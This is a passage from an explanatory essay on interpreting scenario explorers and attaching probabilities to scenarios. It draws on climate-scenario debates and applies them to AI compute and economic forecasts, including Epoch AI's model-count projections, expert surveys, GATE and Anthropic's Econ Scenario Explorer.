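Readers of the IAMC 1.5°C Scenario Explorer, a climate research tool, face a much greater temptation to count pathways and treat the shares as probabilities. The explorer accompanied a 2018 IPCC report and is hosted by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria. According to IAMC (2018), the modelling consortium behind it, the explorer contains more than 400 emissions pathways and serves decision-makers as well as scientists. *A new scenario resource for integrated 1.5°C climate change research* (Huppmann, Rogelj and colleagues, 2018) gives guidance on how to use it.

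They warn mainly that in most cases the collection is not a statistical sample and cannot be used to judge likelihood. They call it an "ensemble of opportunity". Modelling teams answered an open call with scenarios from their own studies, which addressed different questions. Of the 414 scenarios that the IPCC assessed, 189 lead to more than 2°C of warming and 9 stay below 1.5°C throughout. Converting these counts into probabilities of 46% and 2% would mostly measure what the teams had chosen to study.

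Huppmann and colleagues illustrate the point with a technology that burns plants for energy and stores the carbon dioxide underground. Most of the pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C use it, but some don't. Both routes exist in the models, and the choice between them depends partly on what societies prefer, so the larger number of pathways with the technology doesn't show that the goal is harder to reach without it.

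They also advise users to look at the full range instead of only the median, not to generalize from a single hand-picked scenario, and not to press the results too far beyond the original research question. Most of the models minimize the global cost of cutting emissions, for example, so their results are little help in judging which regions would win or lose. A missing scenario may still be possible, since perhaps no study needed it.

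The counts in a compute matrix don't depend on what people choose to submit, but they are just as poor a guide to likelihood, because every combination gets exactly one cell, however odd it is.

More recent climate tools have kept the warning and added ways to sort the scenarios. Scenario Compass' *Guided Exploration* states that the site can't predict which scenario will happen, but it helps users see which are more feasible. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026) proposes weighting scenarios by their relevance, because all scenarios in an unstructured collection carry equal weight. A scenario can be highly relevant to a question and still be unlikely, so these weights aren't probabilities either.

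### Base case, median and average

In the two-factor example, the base case is the median because both distributions are symmetric in logarithms and the builder set both factors to their medians. Either condition can fail in a real explorer.

When compute depends on the tightest of several limits, setting every input at its median can produce a base case above the median outcome. Suppose that chip production and electricity supply would each allow 100 million H100-equivalents in the median case, and that the two are independent. The base case is then 100 million, but the probability that both limits are at least that high is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. With four such limits, the probability would be about 6%. The effect is weaker if the limits rise and fall together, or if one is much tighter than the others.

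In the example with threefold ranges, the mean of the largest run is about 2.1 times its median, because a few very large outcomes pull it up. Someone who used the base case to estimate an expected value, such as the average cost of the electricity, would underestimate it by more than half.

*Global-Change Scenarios* warns that when a chart has three lines, people tend to take the middle one as a confident prediction. Many developers of quantitative scenarios therefore follow an informal rule of always publishing an even number. This leaves no middle line, though a reader can still average the two nearest the centre.

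### Values inside the band

In the two-factor example, the outcome is more likely to fall near the middle of the shaded band than near its edges, though the band's uniform colour can suggest that every value in it is equally likely. If one divides the band into three strips of equal height on a logarithmic axis, the middle strip has a 45% chance of containing the outcome and each outer strip has about a 24% chance. The remaining 7% is the chance that the outcome falls outside the band.

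What "equally likely" means here depends on the axis. AI Economy Timelines' band for 2040 runs from 7.84×10²⁷ to 9.38×10²⁹ FLOP, with the base case at 6.93×10²⁸. The run would have a 93% chance of exceeding the base case if every FLOP value in the band were equally likely, but a 54% chance if every position on the logarithmic axis were. The chart gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

### The dispute over withholding probabilities

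Asking scenario builders for probabilities seems a natural response to such mistakes by readers. Climate researchers have argued about whether to provide them since the IPCC published its emissions scenarios in 2000. Those 40 scenarios came from six computer models, and the scenarios' developers held that it was impossible to assign a likelihood to any of them.

In May 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that people have to assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it (*What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider 2001). Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic argued in the same journal that researchers should instead study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one (*Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic 2001). Nakicenovic was the first author of the scenario report.

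Schneider's side argues that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably do so themselves, without the techniques experts have for controlling bias, as the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises it. A utility deciding on a new substation has to make some judgement of likelihood. If the explorer gives no probabilities, the utility's planners may plan for the base case, which amounts to treating the other two paths as impossible. The IPCC's *Building Experience with Subjective Methods* takes a similar position and asks authors to state openly how they reached their subjective judgements.

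Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues gave the fullest reply in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004). They argue that climate policy involves "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know or can't agree on the right model of the system, the probabilities of its inputs, or the values by which to rank the results. Under these conditions, experts' probabilities may describe the world poorly, and decision-makers are likely to believe whichever experts share their priorities.

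Compute forecasts fit at least part of this description. The probability a forecaster gave the fast path would depend heavily on whether they expected a single run's share of the world's compute to rise at first, as in AI 2027, or to fall, as in AI Economy Timelines.

Lempert and colleagues also worry that people treat any probability distribution as fact once it is expressed in numbers. The worry is fair, but leaving out the numbers doesn't solve the problem. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making observes that many users drop the caveats around a forecast and treat its single line as a prediction. *Global-Change Scenarios* adds that every published scenario implies something about likelihood, since its developers must have thought it likely enough to deserve attention. Readers may also give a vivid extreme scenario more weight than its developers intended.

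Lempert and colleagues offer a more constructive approach, which starts with a proposed policy instead of following the usual procedure of estimating probabilities and then picking the best policy. Analysts run the policy through thousands of possible futures and separate those in which it works from those in which it fails. They then look for cheap ways to protect against the failures. They ask only at the end how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different policy.

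Suppose building the substation early costs $100 million, and lacking it would cost $500 million if compute grows fast and nothing otherwise. Building early pays off on average if the probability of fast growth is above 20%. Two planners who put it at 35% and 60% can agree to build early without agreeing on the probability. But if their estimates are 10% and 30%, they first have to agree on whether it is above 20%.

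In 2008 Morgan and Keith raised a different objection, arguing that detailed scenarios can narrow people's view of the future, although scenarios are usually defended as a way to broaden it. The Center explains in its account of the dispute that people often judge how probable an event is by how easily they can imagine it, and a detailed story makes one future very easy to imagine. People then give too little weight to other routes to the same outcome. Morgan and Keith proposed scenarios that cover whole regions of possible outcomes, so that people can assign probabilities to them.

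This objection applies more to an explorer like the Centre for Future Generations', which tells five stories about AI, than to a plain table of growth rates or to Lempert and colleagues' method, which relies on thousands of computer-generated cases with no plot. By the Center's account, the developers of the IPCC scenarios never used the one strictly correct argument they had against probabilities, that a single line can't have one. That argument wouldn't have helped them much, because the regions around the lines can have probabilities.

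The evidence on overconfidence weakens both positions. If experts' ranges are too narrow, Grubler and Nakicenovic were right to distrust expert probabilities. But users who make up their own probabilities are unlikely to do better, as Schneider argued.

Lempert and colleagues accept probabilities for many physical quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but find them less convincing for the social and economic forces behind emissions. They say the usual procedure is probably more useful when scientists can set firm bounds on a problem or when there are few ways to hedge. They also admit that their own method is more subjective in many respects, because people must decide which futures they are willing to remain vulnerable to.

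In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) concluded that the answer depends on the purpose, the timescale and the analyst's training. They thought human behaviour was especially hard to predict when people respond to the prediction. This is a serious problem for compute forecasts, because a widely believed forecast of a chip shortage could lead someone to build a factory that prevents the shortage.

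The dispute resumed in 2020, when the climate researchers Hausfather and Peters called RCP8.5, a widely used high-emissions scenario, highly unlikely and asked for best-estimate probabilities for all emissions scenarios. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, replied that a single set of probabilities gives decision-makers a false sense of certainty. Flood defences take years to plan and can last more than 50 years, so their designers need to consider unlikely sea levels as well as likely ones. Lawrence and colleagues did agree that the IPCC should say that RCP8.5 is not among the most likely scenarios.

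The case for giving probabilities for compute is stronger in the near term. Forecasters can base estimates for 2028 on facilities already under construction, whereas compute in 2040 depends on investments that nobody has decided on yet. An explorer could reasonably publish a probability for its 2028 band and none for 2040. Probabilities for later years would have to rest largely on expert judgement, such as the judgements Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) gathered for emissions in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*. Without such a survey, a builder who thinks the fast path is unlikely can still label it "unlikely".

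## How can probabilities be attached to scenarios?

A forecaster can put a probability interval around each scenario's path, combine the scenarios using weights that often come from experts, or replace the scenarios with a simulation that runs thousands of combinations of inputs. The resulting probabilities mean different things, and a reader who confuses them can badly misjudge the odds.

### Intervals inside each scenario

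Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many "notable" AI models (those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important) will take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The cumulative total by 2030 is 61 in the conservative scenario, 235 in the median one and 528 in the aggressive one. The paper's interactive tool shows an 80% interval around each path.

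For each future year, the forecasting model first calculates the size of the largest training run from the money spent on its hardware, the computing speed that a dollar buys and the length of the run. It then distributes the other AI models' compute below that size, following the historical pattern in which a few models come close to the top and many use far less. Finally, it draws as many AI models from this distribution as the scenario has for that year and counts those above the threshold.

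Three of the six inputs define the scenarios. Their values for 2030 are:

| Input | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest training run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |

The other three inputs are computing speed per dollar, the length of the largest run, and how compute is spread across models. They don't differ between scenarios, but Epoch AI treats them as uncertain. For example, its 10th percentile for the length of the largest run stays at about 100 days, while its 90th percentile grows 31% a year until runs last about nine months. This uncertainty produces the 80% intervals.

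Each interval is therefore conditional on its scenario. The aggressive scenario's interval gives a range for the count if the largest cluster costs $1 trillion and the two model counts rise as fast as assumed, but it doesn't show how likely those conditions are. Hardware spending alone differs 33-fold between the conservative and aggressive scenarios, and none of the intervals includes that uncertainty.

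The median scenario's 80% interval applies only if that scenario occurs. If the scenario has a 50% probability and the three intervals don't overlap, the count has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of landing in the middle interval, though a reader could easily take the chance to be 80%.

Joining the intervals into one wide band doesn't give 80% coverage either. Suppose the scenarios cover every possibility, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and each interval misses 10% of outcomes at each end. The band from the bottom of the conservative interval to the top of the aggressive one then misses about 2.5% at each end and covers 95%. But the model leaves out wars, natural disasters and the effect of regulation on the number of AI models. If such events had a 10% chance of pushing the count outside the band, coverage would fall to about 86%.

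Epoch AI had some probabilities for the inputs. It asked 13 of its staff for median, 10th percentile and 90th percentile estimates of hardware spending in 2028 and the number of models near the top in 2027. Its chosen paths roughly match their average answers. It did not ask how likely the inputs were to take extreme values together. The conservative scenario combines low spending with few models near the top because that gives the lowest counts. Epoch AI calls this combination plausible but not necessarily likely.

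### Combining scenarios with weights

If each scenario has a probability, the *law of total probability* combines them:

P(outcome) = sum over all scenarios of P(scenario) × P(outcome if that scenario happens).

Averages combine in the same way. Taking Epoch AI's three counts as the average result in each scenario, two invented sets of weights give:

| Weights (conservative / median / aggressive) | Calculation | Mean count by 2030 |
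|---|---|---|
| 25% / 50% / 25% | 0.25 × 61 + 0.50 × 235 + 0.25 × 528 | 265 |
| 50% / 40% / 10% | 0.50 × 61 + 0.40 × 235 + 0.10 × 528 | 177 |

With the symmetric weights, the mean is higher than the median scenario's 235 because the aggressive count is 293 above that figure and the conservative count is only 174 below. A mean of 177 falls between the central projections of two scenarios. It may help with an average budget, but nobody expects that outcome.

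The intervals help answer questions about limits. Suppose a regulator has enough staff to review 300 models, and the chance of exceeding that number is zero in the conservative scenario, 20% in the median one and 95% in the aggressive one (also invented figures). The overall chance is about 34% with the 25/50/25 weights and 18% with the 50/40/10 weights, although both means are below 300.

This calculation requires scenarios that exclude one another and together cover every future. Epoch AI's three paths don't meet both conditions on their own. A world in which the largest cluster costs $80 billion lies between two of them, so somebody has to decide where it belongs. One solution is to assign every possible future to the scenario it most resembles, so that each weight applies to all the futures closest to a path.

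In climate research, Venmans and Carr (2022) weight temperature estimates that each assume a particular emissions or policy scenario, and combine them into a single distribution of future temperatures. They designed this distribution for financial stress tests.

### Asking people for the weights

The most detailed set of weights for AI scenarios comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and runs forecasting surveys. Its survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average.

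Its three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, not how much compute it uses:

| Scenario | Research | Freelance software work | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Half of the jobs that take a person about eight hours | Load a dishwasher in some homes |
| Moderate | Makes rapid advances in fields such as solar cells, with human assistants | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Do this in any US home, as fast as most people |
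| Rapid | Shortens years of research to months or days | Outperforms every human freelancer | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |

A capability counts only if an AI system can do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The capability counts even if regulation or slow adoption keeps people from using it.

The average probabilities were fairly similar across groups:

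| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 16.5% to 60% for slow progress, 30% to 60% for moderate and 5% to 20% for rapid. Every group considered rapid progress the least likely.

Karger and colleagues also asked for economic forecasts under each scenario, and for "unconditional" forecasts that take all the scenarios into account. The economists' median answers included:

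| Forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual US GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| AI's share of US electricity use, 2030 | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| AI's share of US electricity use, 2050 | 5.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |

The economists expected labour force participation to fall from around 62% now to 59.2% in 2050 if progress is slow, and to 55.0% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts expected growth of 5.3% a year by the late 2040s, while the economists expected 3.5%.

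The weights and the conditional forecasts can be checked against the unconditional ones. For AI's share of electricity in 2030, the economists' figures give

0.386 × 2.3% + 0.474 × 4.9% + 0.140 × 7.4% ≈ 4.2%,

close to the 4.0% they stated directly. GDP growth and the 2050 electricity share match almost exactly, but assisted work hours come to 12.6% instead of 10.1%. Medians don't have to add up in the way means do, especially when some people expect very high values, so this mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake.

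Using another group's weights changes the electricity figure very little, to 4.0% with the superforecasters' and 4.3% with the public's. Differences between individuals change it more. Weights of 60/33/7 and 17/63/20 both fall within the middle half of the economists' answers for every scenario, but they give 3.5% and 5.0%.

Knowing which scenario will happen would still leave most of the uncertainty about GDP growth. Karger and colleagues split the total variance of the economists' forecasts for 2030 and found 95% of it within scenarios and 5% between them. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounted for 0.3%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the variation within scenarios may come from people interpreting the same scenario differently, but they think this effect is small. The probabilities given to scenarios probably matter more for Epoch AI's counts, because the count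 in its highest scenario is almost nine times the count in its lowest.

Some answers contradict each other. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance. They expect 4.5% growth in that case, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 2.5% growth overall, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The rapid scenario alone contributes 0.2 × (1² + 2²) = 1.0 to the overall variance, but their stated overall variance is only 0.8² = 0.64. The other scenarios would have to contribute a negative amount, which is impossible. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' fitted distributions failed in this way, depending on the question. The failures may reflect inconsistent beliefs or a poor choice of curve, and the researchers left them out of the variance analysis.

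### What the question asks

Small differences in wording can change what a weight means. An earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute used the same three scenarios but asked what *percentage of panel members* would, in 2030, choose each one as the best match to reality. The institute reported the average answers, such as 23% for rapid progress, as probabilities. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. The institute corrected the report.

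Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. But they also showed respondents the average vote shares from the earlier survey, which were 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The economists' average for moderate progress was 47.4%. People often stay close to a number they have just seen, so the earlier shares may have influenced their answers, though the similarity could also be a coincidence.

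The forum post also objects that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress and that there is no option for stagnation. A survey author replied that a stagnant world would count as slow, the closest match, and that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already happened. Under that reading the weights still add up to 100%, but "slow" includes very different futures, and a forecast conditional on it has to average over all of them.

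Weights also go out of date. Members of the institute's expert panel who answered in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than respondents to the Chicago Fed survey did.

### Comparing ranges instead of scenarios

Ho and colleagues surveyed experts about carbon dioxide emissions in 2100. They divided the possible emissions into six ranges and showed the experts two at a time, and the experts moved a slider to show how much more likely one range was than the other. The researchers avoided asking for probabilities directly because people who estimate the probability of each range tend towards equal probabilities, and their answers often add up to more than 100%.

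Six ranges make 15 pairs, more than the method needs to calculate the probabilities, so the extra answers reveal inconsistencies. If an expert judges range A twice as likely as B, and B twice as likely as C, then A should be four times as likely as C. If those were the only ranges, their probabilities would be 57%, 29% and 14%. The experts then saw the full distribution implied by their answers and could correct it, but most corrections were tiny.

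The experts did not consider all the ranges equally likely, and they disagreed a lot. In the first of three studies, 38 experts considered a future with at most mild climate policies. The middle half of their median estimates spanned a range of 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, around a central value of 54 billion. Across the three studies, only 3 of 66 experts put their median within the range of SSP5, a widely used high-emissions pathway. This doesn't mean SSP5 has a probability of 5%, because an expert with a lower median can still think emissions that high are possible.

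The method would suit compute forecasts well because chip and energy specialists could compare ranges for the largest training run of 2030 without accepting any scenario builder's account of how the world would reach them. But comparing every pair of cells in a 16-cell scenario matrix would take 120 questions.

Another climate survey, *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024), asked 211 IPCC authors how likely they considered different climate outcomes.

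Researchers can also test experts before relying on their forecasts. *The Social Cost of Carbon*, which includes long-term projections of emissions, scored experts on how well they judged their own uncertainty when answering calibration questions. A compute survey could ask about chip sales or data-centre openings for the same purpose, although skill at predicting next quarter's figures may not carry over to forecasts for 2040.

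### Simulating the inputs

A builder can also use the Monte Carlo method instead of scenarios, as in the AI Futures Model. Each run draws one value for every uncertain input and computes one result. If 1,000 results are sorted from smallest to largest, the 100th is roughly the 10th percentile and the 900th roughly the 90th. The probability of crossing a threshold is the share of results above it.

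If the program draws the inputs separately, it treats them as independent. To link two inputs, it can start with two independent draws from a standard normal distribution, z₁ and z₂, and mix them:

x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂,

where ρ is the correlation. It then converts x₁ and x₂ into values of the inputs.

Take the earlier example of total compute multiplied by one run's share, with threefold ranges on either side of each median. Each factor is then its median multiplied by e^(0.857x). If the program draws z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −0.5, total compute is 2.4 times its median. The size of the run depends on the correlation:

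| Correlation | Largest run in this draw, relative to its median | 80% band over all draws |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.1 | 9-fold |
| 0 | 1.5 | 22-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 45-fold |
| 1 | 5.6 | 81-fold |

The uncertainty about each factor is the same in every row, but the 80% band varies from 9-fold to 81-fold. A builder who ignores a correlation between the factors makes the band too narrow if the correlation is positive and too wide if it is negative.

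Epoch AI used 1,000 random repetitions to estimate the ranges for hardware and run length in its model-count tool. It doesn't model how investment interacts with these inputs, although it notes that high investment could speed up hardware improvements or shorten training runs. Including the effect on hardware would widen the range of possible counts, and including the effect on run length would narrow it.

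Simulations and experts can produce quite different estimates of the same quantity. Ho and colleagues compared their experts' estimates with an earlier exercise in which six models produced distributions for emissions in 2100. The median was 87 billion tonnes for the models and 58 billion for the experts. The experts may have been following a shared view in their field. The researchers also suspect that the models' ranges were too wide, because the exercise treated population and economic growth as uncorrelated.

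A simulation can also supply weights for existing scenarios. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares emissions in probabilistic simulations with the emissions that each standard climate scenario implies, to estimate the scenarios' relative likelihoods. A builder could similarly use a Monte Carlo model to count how often the largest training run ends up near the slow, base or fast path.

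More draws reduce only random noise. With 1,000 draws, an estimated probability of 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point. A million draws would make that error negligible, but the estimate would still depend on the distributions, correlations and formula that somebody chose. Unless the builder publishes the inputs behind each draw, a power planner who sees a very high value at the 90th percentile can't tell whether it comes from plentiful chips or from one developer using an unusually large share of them.

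### Do weights give false precision?

The climate researchers' worry about false certainty also applies to scenario weights. Several experts whom Ho and colleagues approached didn't fill in the survey because they considered assigning probabilities to scenarios problematic. The economists' 14.0% for rapid AI progress looks more exact than it is, since the middle half of their answers ranged from about 7% to 20%.

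Answers can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The forum post on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey cites an earlier study by the institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. A gap this large may occur only with very unlikely events, but it shows that some stated probabilities can mean very little.

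When no weights are published, however, users choose their own, as Schneider warned. According to Ho and colleagues, some users pick a few scenarios and ignore the rest, while others treat all scenarios as equally likely. With Epoch AI's counts, a user who looks only at the median scenario would plan for 235 models, and one who weights the three scenarios equally would plan for 275. A cautious regulator might prepare for 528. Equal weights give the aggressive scenario a one-in-three chance, which the user may not have intended.

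This is a good argument for publishing weights, though it doesn't make them accurate. Builders can limit the false precision by rounding the figures, showing how much respondents disagreed, and stating who gave the weights, when, and in answer to what question. They can also show the result under several sets of weights, as with the means of 177 and 265 above.

Publishing the conditional forecasts separately from the weights, as Karger and colleagues do, helps most because users can then replace the weights they disagree with. A user who thinks rapid AI progress is twice as likely as the economists estimate can raise its weight to 28% and reduce the other two weights in proportion. This raises the forecast of AI's share of US electricity use in 2030 from 4.2% to 4.8%.

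## What changes when users can set the assumptions themselves?

A user who replaces a forecaster's scenario weights still has to accept the scenarios themselves. In a sandbox, the user can also change the assumptions inside a scenario, so two people who expect different futures can look for the input they disagree about. But they also have to choose values for inputs that specialists can estimate only very roughly, including one whose plausible range spans a factor of a hundred million.

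### From the Full Takeoff Model to GATE

The Full Takeoff Model, an interactive site from 2023, was an early tool that let users set their own assumptions about AI compute. It accompanied work by the researcher Tom Davidson on how quickly AI might take over the tasks that people do. One of its main settings was the compute needed to train an AI system that could do all of those tasks, with a default of 10³⁶ FLOP. An early user recommended entering one's own values for the five to ten most important settings to see what changed. The same user also suggested trying to make the model reproduce the future one already expected, and noticing how hard that was.

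Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) in March 2025 and took several of its values from Davidson's work. Its documentation lists 35 parameters, of which 13 concern AI and compute, 11 research and development, and 11 the wider economy. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an interactive version in which users could change each parameter within a permitted range, load a preset, and save several runs to compare side by side. They could also switch on optional parts of the model, such as one for investors' doubts about how much work AI will ever be able to do.

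The presets set the parameters to their median, 5th percentile or 95th percentile values. As with slow and fast paths, a combination of extreme values is much more extreme than its label. Epoch AI names four parameters as the most influential, two that link compute to automation and two that determine how much hardware and software research achieves. If these four were independent, normally distributed and equally important, setting each one to the 5% point that slows AI down would put the result at about the 0.05th percentile, or one chance in 2,000. A simulator such as the AI Futures Model of December 2025 avoids this problem because it draws its inputs at random.

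### How compute enters GATE

Users of GATE don't set the growth of compute directly. AI Economy Timelines uses yearly chip budgets that its builder entered, but GATE calculates spending by searching for the mix of consumption and investment that benefits an average household most over time. Some of the investment buys chips, and some pays for research that makes hardware and software more efficient. The stock of physical compute grows with purchases and loses 30% a year as chips fail. GATE converts this stock into effective compute and divides it between training AI systems and running them.

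Users can, however, set how expensive it is to expand quickly. In GATE, a rush to build chips multiplies their cost by

[(1 + a × g)^χ − 1] / (χ × a × g),

where g is the rate at which the world adds chips, as a fraction of the existing stock per year. The other two symbols are settings: a is the time that chip production normally takes to expand (2 years by default), and χ determines how steeply costs rise (4 by default). Adding chips at a rate of 100% of the stock per year therefore costs (3⁴ − 1)/8 = 10 times as much as it would without the rush. At the ends of Epoch AI's range for χ, which runs from 3 to 5, the multiplier is 4.3 or 24.

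The compute needed to automate every task, a setting inherited from the 2023 site, matters more. GATE's default is about 3×10³⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI gives a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The default is a rough central estimate from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who used reference points such as the human brain and evolution.

For example, suppose that the largest AI system has 3×10²⁹ FLOP of effective training compute. If algorithms are ten times as efficient as in early 2025, training it takes 3×10²⁸ FLOP of raw compute, 60 times as much as Grok 4. The default assumption is that letting the system work longer on each task can multiply its effective compute by about another 300, bringing the total to about 10³² FLOP.

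GATE then converts this total into a share of tasks. It puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5×10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10.8 powers of ten below the default requirement. A second setting, the "FLOP gap fraction", has a default of 55%, meaning that automation increases only over the last 55% of that distance. The increase therefore begins at 10 to the power 30.56, or about 3.6×10³⁰ FLOP. Below that point AI can do about 10% of tasks, and above it the share rises in a straight line on the logarithmic scale until it reaches 100%. For a total of 10³², the exponents give

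10% + 90% × (32 − 30.56) / (36.5 − 30.56) ≈ 32%.

The same calculation at the two ends of the range gives very different shares:

| Compute needed to automate every task (FLOP) | Automation starts to increase at (FLOP) | Share of tasks AI can do at 10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 9.6×10²⁸ | 78% |
| 3×10³⁶ (default) | 3.6×10³⁰ | 32% |
| 10⁴¹ | 3.8×10³² | 10% |

In a full run, the requirement would also change how much GATE invests, and so the year in which compute reaches 10³².

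Moving some other sliders slightly changes the whole shape of the path. One parameter measures how much software improves in response to research. If it stays above 1, progress speeds up until it nears a technical ceiling, but below 1, progress slows down even when investment keeps rising. The default is 1.25, and Epoch AI cites estimates from 0.5 to 3.

### Five questions about the economy

Anthropic's Econ Scenario Explorer, released in September 2026, models the US economy up to 2030 and has no setting for compute. On the page that hosts it, *What will our economic future look like?*, users answer five questions about what tasks AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how much more productive it will make people, and how long displaced workers will need to find a new job. The page then shows what the answers imply for growth, wages and unemployment.

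Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe the model and its three presets in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They also had the polling company Morning Consult ask 10,980 American adults similar questions in August 2026. The table converts the settings into everyday units.

| Setting for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Median survey answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
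| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Share of AI-assisted work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% | 47% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% | 55% |
| Months to find a job in a new occupation | 3 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| *Result:* GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
| *Result:* unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

The presets also differ in two settings that none of the five questions covers: the number of new tasks people gain for each task AI takes over, and how quickly employers outside knowledge work advertise new jobs. A user who gives the "extreme" answer to all five questions must also change these two settings to reproduce the extreme preset.

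This model treats compute as one kind of capital among others. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%. They chose this fairly high response because much of the capital that automates knowledge work is compute, which companies can build in a year or two. If the response is only 1%, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32.4% to 21.3%, and the average wage goes from 9.7% above its level without AI to 9.2% below it. This is therefore the first setting to check for anyone who expects chips or electricity to remain scarce, but none of the five questions covers it.

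### What the builders claim for the results

In its guide to the GATE playground, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts that don't represent its own view of the future. It thinks the model is most useful for showing the general dynamics of automation, and that the numbers are much less reliable.

The launch announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), gives the same warning but still reports what the model "predicts". These predictions include investment in compute of more than 10% of world output and economic growth at 2 to 20 times its recent pace of about 3% a year. With the default settings, simulated investment in AI immediately reaches 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this result unrealistic. It is about 100 times the $200 billion that Epoch AI enters as actual spending on compute at the start of 2025.

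GATE's defaults are an unusual base case because Epoch AI doesn't endorse the path they produce together, even though it gives reasons for each default and presents many of them as central estimates. A user who keeps every default therefore still can't quote the result as Epoch AI's forecast.

Much of the extreme early spending comes from the assumption that investors know for certain that AI will eventually automate everything. Users can relax this assumption by turning on an optional part of GATE that gives investors doubts. In Epoch AI's example, investors see a 50% chance that AI can automate at most half of all tasks, a 30% chance that the limit is 80%, and a 20% chance that there is no limit. GATE always treats the highest limit on the list as the true one, so full automation happens in every run of this example, not in one out of five as a user might expect. The percentages only affect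 how much investors spend before they learn the true limit.

The documentation and the technical paper also differ on how investors update their beliefs once AI has automated more than half of all tasks. The documentation splits the discarded 50% probability equally between the two remaining possibilities, raising them from 30% and 20% to 55% and 45%. The paper's formula scales them up in proportion, to 60% and 40%.

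Korinek and colleagues state that their scenarios are not predictions and that they attach no probabilities to them. The public page, however, invites people to make their own predictions about AI and introduces the results with "You predicted one possible future for the economy." But the user has predicted at most five inputs, and the model calculates the rise in GDP from those and the settings that the user left alone.

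Anthropic also shows users how their answers compare with the survey. It reports that the typical respondent's answers come close to the substantial scenario and that about 10% of respondents hold views in line with the extreme one. Readers could easily mistake that 10% for the probability of the extreme scenario, much as the Forecasting Research Institute once reported vote shares as probabilities. Matching the median shows that a user's answers are common, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

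The comparison also draws on fewer people than the headline figure. Morning Consult asked each respondent about either 2027 or 2030, chosen at random, and Korinek and colleagues used only the answers about 2030 to set the model's inputs. The median results come from the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. For all of them, the researchers kept the remaining settings at the substantial scenario's values, which partly explains why the public's results are close to that scenario.

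### Tracing a disagreement to an input

Epoch AI's main argument for GATE's interactive version is that it makes the important assumptions explicit, which should make debate more transparent. Korinek and colleagues similarly want people to state disagreements about AI's economic effects as disagreements about a few measurable parameters.

Their own results show how useful this can be. Suppose two economists accept everything in the extreme scenario about AI itself, but one thinks that employers cut wages quickly when demand falls and the other thinks that they rarely do. The model then gives these results for knowledge workers in 2030:

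| How wages adjust | Knowledge workers' wages compared with no AI | Their unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half of the gap closes in a year (default) | −11.5% | 17.9% |
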